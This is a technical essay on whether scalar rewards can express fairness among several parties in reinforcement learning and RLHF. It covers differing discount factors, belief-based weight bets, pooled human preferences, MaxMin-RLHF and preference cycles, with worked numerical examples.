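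*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compares this method (under the spelling Chebyshev) with weighted sums in small discrete environments. The method found solutions that weighted sums missed and did better in one experiment, but weighted sums did better in another. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) tests deep policies that take the desired trade-off as an input, and finds that they miss parts of the range of good trade-offs and sometimes settle on solutions that are only locally good. These results show that deep policies can miss fair compromises, but not that a lack of capacity is the cause.

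Giving the reward model more capacity does not remove the limits of a single number either. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies networks that learn a scalar reward from people's comparisons. In its example, two-thirds of people prefer response 1 to response 2, two-thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two-thirds prefer 3 to 1. A network that cannot tell responses 1 and 3 apart must score them equally, even though most people prefer 3. Telling all three apart still does not let a network fit the comparisons, because it would have to score 1 above 2, 2 above 3, and 3 above 1. In experiments with synthetic data and three real datasets, the best fit often came from a representation of intermediate size.

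### A reward that changes during training

Theorem 1 concerns a fixed reward, but designers can recompute the weights as the policy changes. Skalse and Abate themselves propose following the slope of any differentiable welfare function of the expected returns. Because the minimum has a kink, they offer a smooth version:

soft minimum = (J₁e^(−αJ₁) + … + Jₖe^(−αJₖ)) / (e^(−αJ₁) + … + e^(−αJₖ))

This approaches the true minimum as α grows, but it can fall when a well-off party gains. With α = 1, the returns (0, 1) score 0.27 and (0, 3) only 0.14, so an agent could raise its score by throwing away part of B's return without helping A. A safer choice is −(1/α) times the logarithm of the average of e^(−αJᵢ), which also approaches the minimum as α grows but always rises when any party gains.

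The weights also have to be calculated from estimates, and noise in the estimates distorts the weights. If the designers maximise the sum of the logarithms of the expected returns, a party whose expected return is 0.5 should have a weight of 1/0.5 = 2. If their estimate of that return is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, the estimate is right on average, but the weight averages 2.08. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops a method that reduces this bias. The amount of experience the method needs to reach an error of ε grows as 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate.

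Where the welfare function enters the algorithm also matters. PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, limits how far each update can move the policy, using an estimate of how much better each action is than average. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that applying non-linear functions inside this update failed in practice, because PPO's limit relies on the estimate being fixed and linear. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer's version of PPO for Gini welfare did well in traffic control, but it computes the weights first and then gives PPO an ordinary weighted sum.

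### One score for the whole run

The telescoping reward splits the welfare of a run into steps, but some training methods do not need the split. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the basic policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) × Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)]

Here τ is a run, R(τ) is its score, θ stands for the network's parameters, and π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the network gives to the action it took at step t. The formula makes the actions in high-scoring runs more likely. In the derivation, the probability of a run is a product of the network's probabilities and the environment's. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they do not depend on θ. Shen and colleagues define R(τ) as a discounted sum of step rewards, but the derivation does not use this definition, so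 the score can also be the minimum of the parties' returns.

Suppose an agent gives one unit to A or B in each of two rounds, choosing A with probability p each time. The minimum of the two parties' totals is 1 if each receives a unit and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 2p(1 − p), which has slope −1.2 at p = 0.8. The policy-gradient formula gives the same result without any step rewards. Only the runs AB and BA have a non-zero minimum, and their combined probability is 0.32. In each, the log-probability gradients add up to 1/0.8 − 1/0.2 = −3.75, and 0.32 × −3.75 = −1.2. The update therefore makes the agent choose A less often.

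The drawback is that every action in a run gets the same credit, even if it made no difference, which makes the updates noisy. The usual remedy is to credit each action only with the rewards that follow it, or to train a critic that predicts future rewards. Shen and colleagues prove that dropping the earlier rewards leaves the average update unchanged, but doing so requires a reward for each step, which the telescoping reward provides. Methods based on Bellman equations, such as Q-learning, cannot work without per-step rewards, which is why Abdolmaleki and colleagues describe non-linear welfare functions as hard to combine with them.

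GRPO uses one score per response. It generates several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their average score from each score, divides the result by their standard deviation, and gives every token in a response the same credit. It can therefore train for outcome fairness between parties affected by the same response without a new algorithm, using a score that combines their returns.

However, dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective when different prompts affect different parties. Suppose two responses to A's prompt score 0 and 1, while two responses to B's prompt score 0 and 0.1. GRPO turns both pairs into −1 and 1, so A's gain of 1 counts the same as B's gain of 0.1. When improving the answer to one prompt worsens the answer to the other, the update no longer optimizes the expected score.

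### What no network changes

Even when the policies are large networks, a coin flip between two of them has an expected score equal to the average of their expected scores, so no reward function can rank a fair lottery above all of its outcomes.

Memory also usually ends with the run. A language model that talks with A in one conversation and B in another may have no record in the second of what happened in the first. If a reward scores each conversation separately, it gives the model no reason to make up in one for what happened in the other. The people who train the model can see both conversations and adjust the reward's weights, which is one reason a changing reward achieves more than a fixed one.

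*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters with an example of three employees who share toxic tasks. Harm rises fastest around a dose of 25 in a day and 400 in a month. Apart from random variation, the most skilled employee receives 17.5 from the most toxic task, and the others would receive 28 and 56. Only that employee can do the task without passing the daily level, but doing it for 30 days gives a dose of 525. Somebody else therefore has to do it on some days and receive at least 28. If a run lasts a month, a single score can weigh the daily harm against the monthly harm, but it misses harm that builds up over many months unless each run starts with a record of earlier doses.

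Designers can sometimes make one run produce several outcomes. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues train a language model to write several answers at once. They score the set by drawing random weights, taking the best answer's score under each draw, and averaging the results. If the possible answers have returns of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), a pair with both extremes scores 0.75, two copies of one extreme score 0.5, and one extreme with the compromise scores 0.58. The reward is therefore highest for a pair with one answer for each party. Picking one of its answers at random would give each party an expected return of 0.5, as the coin flip does. The limit on lotteries still applies, but to lotteries over whole sets of answers.

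Finally, memory does not help an agent with returns it cannot observe. Suppose A or B receives one unit with equal probability, and the agent then gives a second unit to the party more likely to have missed out. If its only information is a report that is right 80% of the time, the smaller of the two returns averages at most 0.8. If the designers know who received the first unit, they can score every run correctly, so the reward still expresses outcome fairness perfectly, but the agent can achieve it in at most 80% of runs on average. A language model has the same problem when its transcript records what it wrote but not how each person fared afterwards.

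## What if the parties differ in patience or in what they expect to happen?

A Markov reward can normally express a weighted sum of the parties' returns, as Theorem 1 allows. But this requires that the parties discount the future at the same rate and agree about how the environment works. If they differ on either, the weights have to change during the run, and a Markov reward cannot express changing weights.

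### Different discount factors

Suppose A has a discount factor of 0.9 and B has one of 0.99, and the designers weight them equally. The objective is then the expected value of

Σₜ [0.9ᵗ × R_A(sₜ, aₜ) + 0.99ᵗ × R_B(sₜ, aₜ)]

At step t, B's reward counts (0.99/0.9)ᵗ = 1.1ᵗ times as much as A's:

| Step | 0 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's weight divided by A's | 1 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 117 | 13,781 |

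This drift comes from judging outcomes by each party's preferences at the start of the run. At that point, a unit at step 50 is worth 0.005 to A and 0.61 to B, so both gain if the agent serves A early and B later.

*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) shows that when parties differ in patience, the best policy may need memory even if they all receive identical rewards. Suppose an agent can give two parties 1 each now or 1.03 each one step later, and their discount factors are 0.9 and 0.99. At step 0, the total discounted reward is 2 for acting now and 1.95 for waiting, so the agent should act now. At step 50, the totals are 0.610 and 0.622, so it should wait, although the state and the choice are the same. The paper also shows that the agent only has to remember how many steps have passed, and that an algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time.

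*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example with two conflicting aims, which we can treat as two parties, A and B. At every step, the agent either plays or works. Playing gives A a reward of 0.5, and working gives B a reward of 0.3. A's discount factor is 0.5 and B's is 0.9.

| Plan | A's return | B's return | Sum |
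|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play exactly once. There is only one state, so a Markov reward assigns one fixed number to playing and another to working. Either one action is always better or all plans tie, so no Markov reward makes playing exactly once the only optimal plan.

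Randomizing does not help, because if the agent plays with the same probability p at every step, the sum is 3 − 2p, which is never more than 3. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* proves more generally that, with several discount factors, every stationary policy may fall short of the best policy by some fixed amount. Unlike with max-min, the obstacle here is the need for memory. A stationary policy can match the occupancy measure of any policy with memory when there is one discount factor, but when there are two, each party has its own occupancy measure, and a single stationary policy may be unable to match both.

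### Pitis's impossibility result

Pitis asks when an agent can combine the preferences of several parties and still have preferences that depend only on the current state. The result uses these conditions:

- The preferences of the agent and of every party satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- They are also dynamically consistent, meaning that today's ranking of plans for tomorrow is the same as tomorrow's ranking.
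- If every party is indifferent between two plans, so is the agent.
- The method works for any preferences the parties might have, and it gives every party some influence.

No method satisfies all of these conditions if the environment offers at least three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two. By Harsanyi's theorem, the agent's value must be a weighted sum of the parties' values. Suppose A has a discount factor of 0.9 and B has one of 0.99, and that two plans starting tomorrow differ in value by 1 for A but are equally good for B. Tomorrow, the agent's values for the plans will differ by A's weight, w. Today, A's values differ by only 0.9, so the agent's differ by 0.9w. The agent must therefore have a discount factor of 0.9. But the same argument with two plans that differ only for B shows that it must be 0.99, which is a contradiction. The contradiction doesn't arise if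 all parties have the same discount factor.

Pitis's solution is to let the weights depend on the history. After each step, the agent multiplies each party's weight by that party's discount factor. To turn this into a reward, designers add one number yᵢ per party to the state. It starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by γᵢ/γ, where γ is the agent's own discount factor. The reward is

w_A × y_A × R_A(s, a) + w_B × y_B × R_B(s, a)

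With γ = 0.99, y_B stays at 1 and y_A shrinks towards 0. With γ = 0.9, the total for each run would be the same, but y_B would grow without limit, which makes training harder.

If the discount factors are constant, the agent only needs to track the time, as Feinberg and Shwartz explain in *Mixed Criteria*. If they vary with the state and action, as Pitis allows, the agent needs to track their running products. Unlike the stock, neither record shows what anyone has received. If bad luck leaves A with nothing in the early steps, A's weight falls just as fast.

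### What happens if the weights are reset

An agent that goes back to equal weights at every step abandons its own plan. In the example, it plays today and intends to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice with the same weights, so it plays again, and it never starts working. Judged from the start, this is the worst plan in the table. (Pitis suggests that it is the worst possible, but working once and then playing forever scores only 0.8.)

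Giving both parties the same discount factor does not solve the problem either. If the rewards stay the same, playing earns 0.5 at every step and working earns 0.3, so the agent again plays forever.

Economists have studied the same conflict. *Collective dynamic choice* (2015) proves that when people with different time preferences share a stream of consumption, every Pareto-efficient method of combining their utilities is time-inconsistent unless one person dictates the result. Millner and Heal (2018) reply in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* that this definition of consistency includes a separate requirement, called time invariance, that the group rank future plans in the same way at every date. Letting the weights drift violates time invariance but keeps the group to its plan. If the weights are fixed instead, time invariance holds, but the group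 may abandon its plan later.

They argue that drifting weights are usually fairer within a fixed group. In their example, the twins Ada and Bertha inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada is impatient and spends most of hers in ten years, while Bertha saves. Suppose Ada has $20,000 left and Bertha $80,000. A planner who goes back to the original weights would take $30,000 from Bertha and give it to Ada. Most people would object, because Ada has already enjoyed her share. Drifting weights avoid this transfer because they are equivalent to fixed weights on each twin's utility over the whole period since the inheritance.

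The argument is weaker if the people change. Under drifting weights, the preferences at the start govern every later step, so Pitis objects that later generations would be stuck with their ancestors' choices. The proposed compromise, historical discounting, mixes some of the original weights, or those of the current generation, back in at every step:

new yᵢ = η × yᵢ × γᵢ/γ + (1 − η) × wᵢ

Here the y's replace the weights in the reward, and η is between 0 and 1. At η = 1 the weights drift without resetting, and at η = 0 they reset at every step. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, equal starting weights of 1, γ = 0.99 and η = 0.99, A's weight falls to a tenth of B's instead of to zero. In the play-and-work example with γ = 0.9, the agent plays exactly once if η is above 0.9, but forever if η is 0.6 or less. So a little resetting does little harm, but a lot brings back the original problem.

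### Different beliefs

The weights also change over time if the parties disagree about what will happen. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two parties who choose a policy for a shared agent. Each party has its own utility function and its own probabilities for how the environment behaves. Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have already taken them into account, that the agent remembers everything it observes, and that it can randomize between policies.

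Each party judges a policy by its own probabilities before the run starts. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for both parties by their own lights. Critch shows that this is true exactly when the policy maximises

w_A × E_A[U_A] + w_B × E_B[U_B]

for some weights that are not negative and add up to 1, where E_A uses A's probabilities and E_B uses B's. (Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, state the same result with a stricter definition of Pareto-optimality. That version fails if a weight is zero, because the agent may then waste something that the ignored party could have had.)

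Each expectation is an average over everything the agent might observe. The part of A's expectation that follows an observation o is multiplied by P_A(o), the probability that A gave to o. Once the agent has observed o, it should therefore maximise

w_A × P_A(o) × E_A[U_A | o] + w_B × P_B(o) × E_B[U_B | o]

Suppose A and B start with weights of 0.5 each, and A thinks the probability of rain is 0.9 while B thinks it is 0.1. If it rains, the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. If it stays dry, the ratio is 1 to 9. After two rainy days, the ratio is 81 to 1 if both parties treat the days as independent. When parties have the same beliefs, their weights are always multiplied by the same number, so the ratio stays fixed.

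Critch illustrates the effect with a robot that divides a cake. A whole cake is worth 30 to either party, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. In the original, the parties disagree about the cake's colour, but the weather works just as well:

| Division | Score after rain | Score after a dry day |
|---|---|---|
| All to A | 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 0.1 × 30 = 3 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 |
| All to B | 0.1 × 30 = 3 | 0.9 × 30 = 27 |

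The robot gives the whole cake to whoever predicted the weather better. Before the run, each party expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy but only 20 from an equal split, so both prefer this policy. In effect, they have bet on the weather. Critch proves that no fixed weights can do as well for both. With equal weights, the robot always splits the cake, and with weights unequal enough to give one party everything, it favours that party whatever the weather.

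A reward can express the bet if the state records the weather. Over a longer run, the state has to record the probability each party assigned to the whole sequence of observations, which again takes one number per party.

### Training an agent that settles bets

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, turn the problem into one with a single scalar reward. They imagine an environment that begins with a hidden, weighted coin toss. If the coin picks A, the world follows A's beliefs and the agent receives A's utility. Otherwise, it follows B's beliefs and the agent receives B's utility. The agent never sees the coin, but its observations make one side more likely, and the probability that the coin picked A is exactly A's current weight. (Critch's earlier definition multiplies the probability of each observation by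 the party's weight, which is a mistake because the probabilities then no longer add up to 1.)

Designers with a simulator of each party's beliefs could therefore train the agent with ordinary methods by picking a simulator at random for each run. Real-world experience would not work the same way, because the agent would learn the actual frequencies and ignore what the parties believe.

Desai and colleagues tested such an agent on a small grid that represents a frozen lake. A wanted the agent to reach one goal and believed that its moves always succeed. B wanted it to reach another and believed that each move fails with probability 0.2. When moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for B's goal but turned towards A's after eight moves. Eight successes in a row have probability 1 under A's beliefs and about 0.17 under B's, so the ratio of A's weight to B's had grown about sixfold.

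When the researchers made the ice slippery, the agent's first move failed. A had considered this impossible, so A's weight fell permanently to zero. A party that is certain of something can therefore lose all its influence if it is wrong once.

### Would the parties still call it fair?

After it rains, both parties agree about the weather, and B gets no cake. B may well ask why it should lose its share because of a wrong forecast. Critch answers that both parties preferred this policy to an equal split when they chose it, and that any policy with fixed weights would have left at least one of them expecting less. Critch and Russell add that the parties must be willing to uphold the contract after its bets are settled.

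Desai and colleagues examined this risk by simulating how much future reward the losing party expected at each point in a run. On the reliable ice, B's expectations stayed high until the agent turned away from B's goal, then fell sharply. On the slippery ice, A's fell immediately. Once its expectations fall, the losing party has little reason to keep cooperating. A NeurIPS 2018 reviewer of the paper also doubted that people would accept such a policy, since they often prefer a fair result to a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else.

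A deeper objection is that the gain from the bet is an illusion. Each party expects 27, or 54 together, but the cake is worth at most 40 in total if the robot splits it and only 30 if it doesn't. Under outcome fairness with the minimum, the bet scores 0 in every run and the equal split scores 20, whatever anyone believes about the weather. Differences in patience, by contrast, allow real gains. A can value early rewards more and B later ones without either being mistaken, so giving A the early rewards and B the later ones benefits both by their own standards.

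Pitis raises a related objection to the bet, that the agent may know more than the parties. If it knows the probability of rain is 0.9, it can predict that the bet will give A 27 on average and B only 3. Pitis therefore suggests trying to unify the parties' probabilities, or judging all their interests by the agent's probabilities, which would bring back fixed weights.

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers a more cautious rule for when agreement should count. In its example, two politicians compare a reform with the status quo, and the rule requires society to accept the reform only if it is at least as good for each of them under every probability from 0.2 to 0.8. The cake bet would fail this test because no probability of rain makes it better than an equal split for both parties. It is better for A only if the probability is above 2/3, and for B only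 if it is below 1/3.

A party can also gain by lying about its beliefs. In the cake example, suppose A believes that rain has a probability of 0.9 but tells the designers 0.5. After rain, the weights are 5 to 1, and A still gets the whole cake. After a dry day they are 5 to 9, and the cake is split equally, because that scores 280 against 270 for giving everything to B. A therefore expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, compared with 27 if it is honest. One NeurIPS reviewer had thought that the method removes this problem, because a party gains influence when its stated model fits the observations. Critch lists designing a method that rewards honesty as an open problem.

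## What happens when a language model is trained on the judgements of many people?

Developers usually train language models on human judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first fine-tune a model on good example answers, which gives a starting policy, π₀. Next they show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a second network, the reward model, to the choices. Finally, they train the language model to maximise

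E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for the whole response y to the prompt x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if π and π₀ give every response the same probability and grows as those probabilities differ more. A larger β keeps the model π closer to its starting point, π₀.

Because the score covers a whole response, it could express outcome fairness if developers knew what each response was worth to each group. But people's choices between pairs of responses don't show these values directly, so developers have to learn them before they can build fairness into the score.

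### What pooled choices leave out

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. It assumes that a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95%.

Suppose response 1 beats response 2 in 60% of comparisons, and nobody records who made which choice. Everyone might value response 1 more by 0.41. Or three-quarters of people might value response 1 more by 1.38, while the rest value response 2 more by 6. Both populations produce the same 60%, but in the second, response 2 is worth 0.46 more on average. More anonymous comparisons of these responses would not show which population made the choices. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove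 that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal how responses rank by average reward, for any continuous model of choice.

With enough data, standard training ranks responses by their Borda count instead, which is how often a response wins against the alternatives that people happened to compare it with. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with three equally common types of reader:

| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average | Minimum |
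|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |

The medium summary has the highest Borda count because it wins 50.3% of comparisons with each of the others. Shirali and colleagues call this a drawback, since its average reward is the lowest. Yet someone who wants outcome fairness would also choose the medium summary, because it is the only one that gives every type something.

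That agreement is a coincidence, since a Borda count also depends on which responses the developers show people. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, the top response changes when a third response makes up 4% of the alternatives instead of 2%. They also estimated rewards for 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys. Changing how often each answer appeared as an alternative could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. In half of the 306 cases, shifting 23% of the alternatives was enough.

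The loss can be large even for developers who care only about average utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, consider utilities between 0 and 1 and a number k that measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. If each person makes only one comparison, then for any training method there is some population in which the best policy gives at least

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

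times as much average utility as the trained one. With k = 5, people choose correctly 99.3% of the time when the stakes are highest, but this ratio is still 2.53. Without the KL penalty, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad when k is large, and with the penalty it can grow exponentially in k.

### Learning who prefers what

Developers can recover more if they record who made each choice. Shirali and colleagues show that two choices by the same person are enough to estimate how much people disagree, which allows a partial correction. If every type judges every pair, developers can recover the average reward exactly by keeping only the unanimous judgements. Suppose A prefers response 1 with odds of 4 to 1 and B prefers response 2 with odds of 400 to 1. When they agree, the odds are 100 to 1 that they both chose response 2. This works because the odds multiply, so their logarithms,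 which are the differences in reward, add.

The researchers tested this with the language model Llama-3-8B and three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous choices agreed with the average reward in 89.6% of test cases, and one trained only on unanimous choices agreed in 93.9%. Using only unanimous choices wastes data, because it discards every disagreement. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, this waste is unavoidable for a broad class of methods that train the policy directly on choices, but training a separate reward model for each type avoids it.

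Max-min also depends on how one person's values compare with another's, which people's choices between responses do not show, even when developers know each person's group. Suppose response 1 is worth 2 to A and 1 to B, while response 2 is worth 0 to A and 2 to B. Response 1 has the higher minimum, 1 to 0. Adding 5 to all of A's values changes none of A's choices, but the values become (7, 1) and (5, 2), so response 2 now has the higher minimum. Nash welfare has a similar problem. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, plus perhaps a constant, gives the same ranking for every set of values that fits the choices.

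This resembles Skalse and Abate's Theorem 1, but the obstacle is in the data, not the reward. Developers can avoid it by choosing a zero point, such as the starting model's average score for each group, and then maximising the smallest gain any group makes over it. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) measures improvements in safety from such a baseline. The choice is not neutral, because it ignores how badly a group was served at the start. The units are also questionable, because careless answers shrink the differences in a group's reward even if the group has a lot at stake.

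### MaxMin-RLHF

An early attempt to train a language model for the worst-off group came from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They first try to prove that a single reward model must fail. For each group, they compare the policy trained on pooled choices with the policy that would suit that group best, and score both by the group's own reward, including the KL penalty. Their theorem states that the difference, which they call the alignment gap, is at least a constant times

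ε × (1 − η) / β²

where η is the group's share of the feedback and ε measures how unusual its preferences are. Small and unusual groups therefore fare worst. The bound should contain the square of ε(1 − η), because the proof squares the error in the reward, and the gap between two nearly identical groups shrinks with the square of their difference.

Chakraborty and colleagues' argument shows that fitting one reward model to choices pooled from different groups averages the groups' preferences in proportion to how much feedback each group gives. Their theorem does not show that a scalar reward cannot express fairness, because if two groups want different responses, any one policy falls short of what at least one of them wants, including the max-min policy they recommend.

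The method has two stages. The first starts with one reward model per group, then alternates between assigning each person to the model that best explains their choices and refitting each model to the people assigned to it. Developers therefore don't need to know who belongs to which group, but they need to know which choices came from the same person and how many groups to look for. The second stage repeatedly finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model to raise that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty.

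In a small experiment with the language model GPT-2, 80% of the feedback favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min method produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two aims hardly conflict, so the experiment is a better test of whether the method reflects a minority's preference than of how it balances conflicting preferences.

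The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 playing the part of the human judges. As the majority grew from half of the users to ten-elevenths, a single reward model's accuracy on the minority's choices fell from 70% to 42%, which is worse than guessing. Chakraborty and colleagues then measured how often each trained model's answers beat those of the original Tulu2-7B, according to each group's preferences. These are the win rates for groups A and B in three datasets, where A is the majority in the last row:

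| Training | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| Single reward, groups equal | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
| Single reward, 10 to 1 | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

In the last row, the minority's win rate is below 50% in every dataset, so training seems to have made the model worse for the minority. But the max-min method seems to have learned from evenly split users, so the middle row is the fairer comparison, and the method's advantage is smaller there. Each test used only 50 prompts, so a single win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

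### The penalty makes the fair policy unique

Without a KL penalty, the best that a weighted sum can do for a fair lottery is to make it tie with other policies. The penalty breaks the tie. For fixed weights, the policy with the highest penalised score is

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp((w_A r_A(y) + w_B r_B(y)) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. No other policy scores as high, because the penalty is strictly convex. As in the max-min game, the fair policy is a best response to the opponent's weights, so it must be the policy in this formula. One weighted reward therefore has the max-min policy as its only optimum.

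Suppose the possible responses are again worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) to groups A and B, the starting policy picks each equally often, and β = 0.1. With equal weights, the best policy is the same one that Park and colleagues' entropy bonus produces, because the divergence from a uniform policy equals a constant minus the entropy. This policy picks (1, 0) and (0, 1) 42% of the time each, giving each group an expected value of 0.48.

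The weighted reward still ranks the policies in the wrong order. With a penalty of 0.11, always favouring A scores 0.5 − 0.11 = 0.39, while always compromising scores 0.4 − 0.11 = 0.29. Under the max-min objective with the same penalty, favouring A scores −0.11 and compromising scores 0.29, so compromising is better. The reward expresses fairness only in the weaker sense, and only when combined with the penalty, which, like the entropy bonus, is not part of the reward.

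Huang and colleagues claim that in MaxMin-RLHF the opponent's best weights always fall on a single group, so that developers could find that group and train for it alone. A simple case shows that this is false. Let there be two responses, worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a starting policy that picks each half the time. The opponent wants the weights that minimise the policy's best attainable score, which for a single prompt is

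β × ln E₀[exp((w_A r_A + w_B r_B) / β)]

where E₀ averages over the starting policy's responses. (This is the formula for exponential utility with λ = 1/β.) With β = 0.1, the score is 0.93 if all the weight is on one group and 0.5 if the weights are equal, so the best weights are (½, ½). Training for A alone would give B almost nothing.

The mistake probably comes from confusing whether the weights or the policy is chosen first. Once the policy is fixed, the opponent can do no better than to put all the weight on the worst-off group. But the formula requires the weights to be chosen before the policy, and Huang and colleagues themselves prove that the best attainable score is a convex function of the weights. Such a function can have its lowest point anywhere, including where the weight is split between groups.

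Their claim does hold when a group would remain worst off even if the developers trained for it alone. Suppose the starting policy picks A's response 90% of the time. With β = 0.1, weights of 0.39 for A and 0.61 for B make the two responses equally likely. With β = 0.5, the trained policy still picks A's response 55% of the time, even with all the weight on B. The penalty therefore limits how far training can correct a model that started out favouring one group.

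Huang and colleagues' approach is useful for fairness. The best attainable score depends only on the starting policy, so developers can estimate the weights from a set of its responses and then train the model once. The researchers did this for a safety constraint, using 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the estimates predicted the trained models' safety well.

### When the majority goes round in circles

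Pooled choices can also form a cycle that no scalar reward fits. In an example from Dong and colleagues, different two-thirds majorities prefer response 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. To predict these choices, a reward would have to fall by ln 2 ≈ 0.69 at each step around the cycle and still return to its starting value, which is impossible. The best-fitting reward scores all three responses equally and predicts 50% for each pair.

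Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's error, beyond the unavoidable randomness of people's choices, into two parts:

excess error = embedding loss + agreement cost

Embedding loss is the error from responses that the network cannot distinguish, and agreement cost is the error from preferences that it can distinguish but no scalar score can fit. If a network cannot distinguish responses 1 and 3, the preferences it averages together cancel out, leaving no cycle. Its excess error is 0.057 per comparison, all of it embedding loss. A network that distinguishes all three responses has the same excess error, but all of it is agreement cost.

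A richer representation thus exposes more cycles, and Dong and colleagues argue that it can also make the total fit worse. In their experiments on synthetic choices, joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot dialogues, a larger representation lowered the embedding loss but raised the agreement cost, so an intermediate size often fitted best. When each larger representation contains the smaller ones, as in the synthetic tests, a reward model can ignore the added details, so the extra information cannot itself cause the rise in total error. The rise must come from how closely the rewards were fitted or from restrictions on them.

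Majority preferences may often contain cycles. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model can reproduce the majority's preferences only if those preferences contain no cycle. They also prove that, with at least three judges, the chance of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. The second result assumes that each judge's ranking comes from a random process in which any order is possible. Real people share many judgements, such as a dislike of nonsense, so the result is weak evidence about how often cycles occur in practice.

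Cycles matter less for fairness between known groups. Suppose three equally large groups rank the responses 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, and each values its first choice at 2, its second at 1 and its last at 0. If people always pick the response they prefer, their pooled choices form exactly the cycle above. But every response gives the groups 2, 1 and 0 in some order, so every symmetric welfare function scores the three responses equally, and a scalar reward can do the same. The cycle comes from counting how many people prefer one response to another, and it disappears once developers learn how much each group values each response.

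Liu and colleagues recommend Nash learning from human feedback, which uses no reward model. Two copies of a language model compete to write the response that people would more often prefer. Without a KL penalty, the solution for the three-response cycle gives each response a third of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's worst-case loss of average utility is close to the smallest possible, with or without a limit on how far the policy may move from its starting point.

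Despite the shared name, Nash learning does not maximise Nash welfare. Liu and colleagues show that it mixes responses only if no single response beats every other by majority vote. If 51% of people prefer response 1 and 49% prefer response 2, the unpenalised method always gives response 1. It can protect a minority when the majority's preferences conflict, but not when a stable majority agrees.

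### Training for fairness since MaxMin-RLHF

*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) describes max-min as the standard approach to group fairness in RLHF and examines whether it still works when the minority provides little data. In that case, the training algorithm gives the most weight to the worst-off group's reward, which is also the hardest to learn. The paper proposes that the groups' reward models share a representation, so that feedback from a large group helps the model interpret a small group's feedback.

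Other researchers have changed the welfare function. *TriAlign* (2026) maximises the sum of ln(Rᵢ + ε) over social groups, where Rᵢ is a group's return and ε is a small positive constant. Without ε, the sum would be the logarithm of Nash welfare, and a return of zero would make it infinitely negative. Adding ε prevents this but gives up part of Nash welfare's main advantage, because rescaling one group's returns can now change the ranking.

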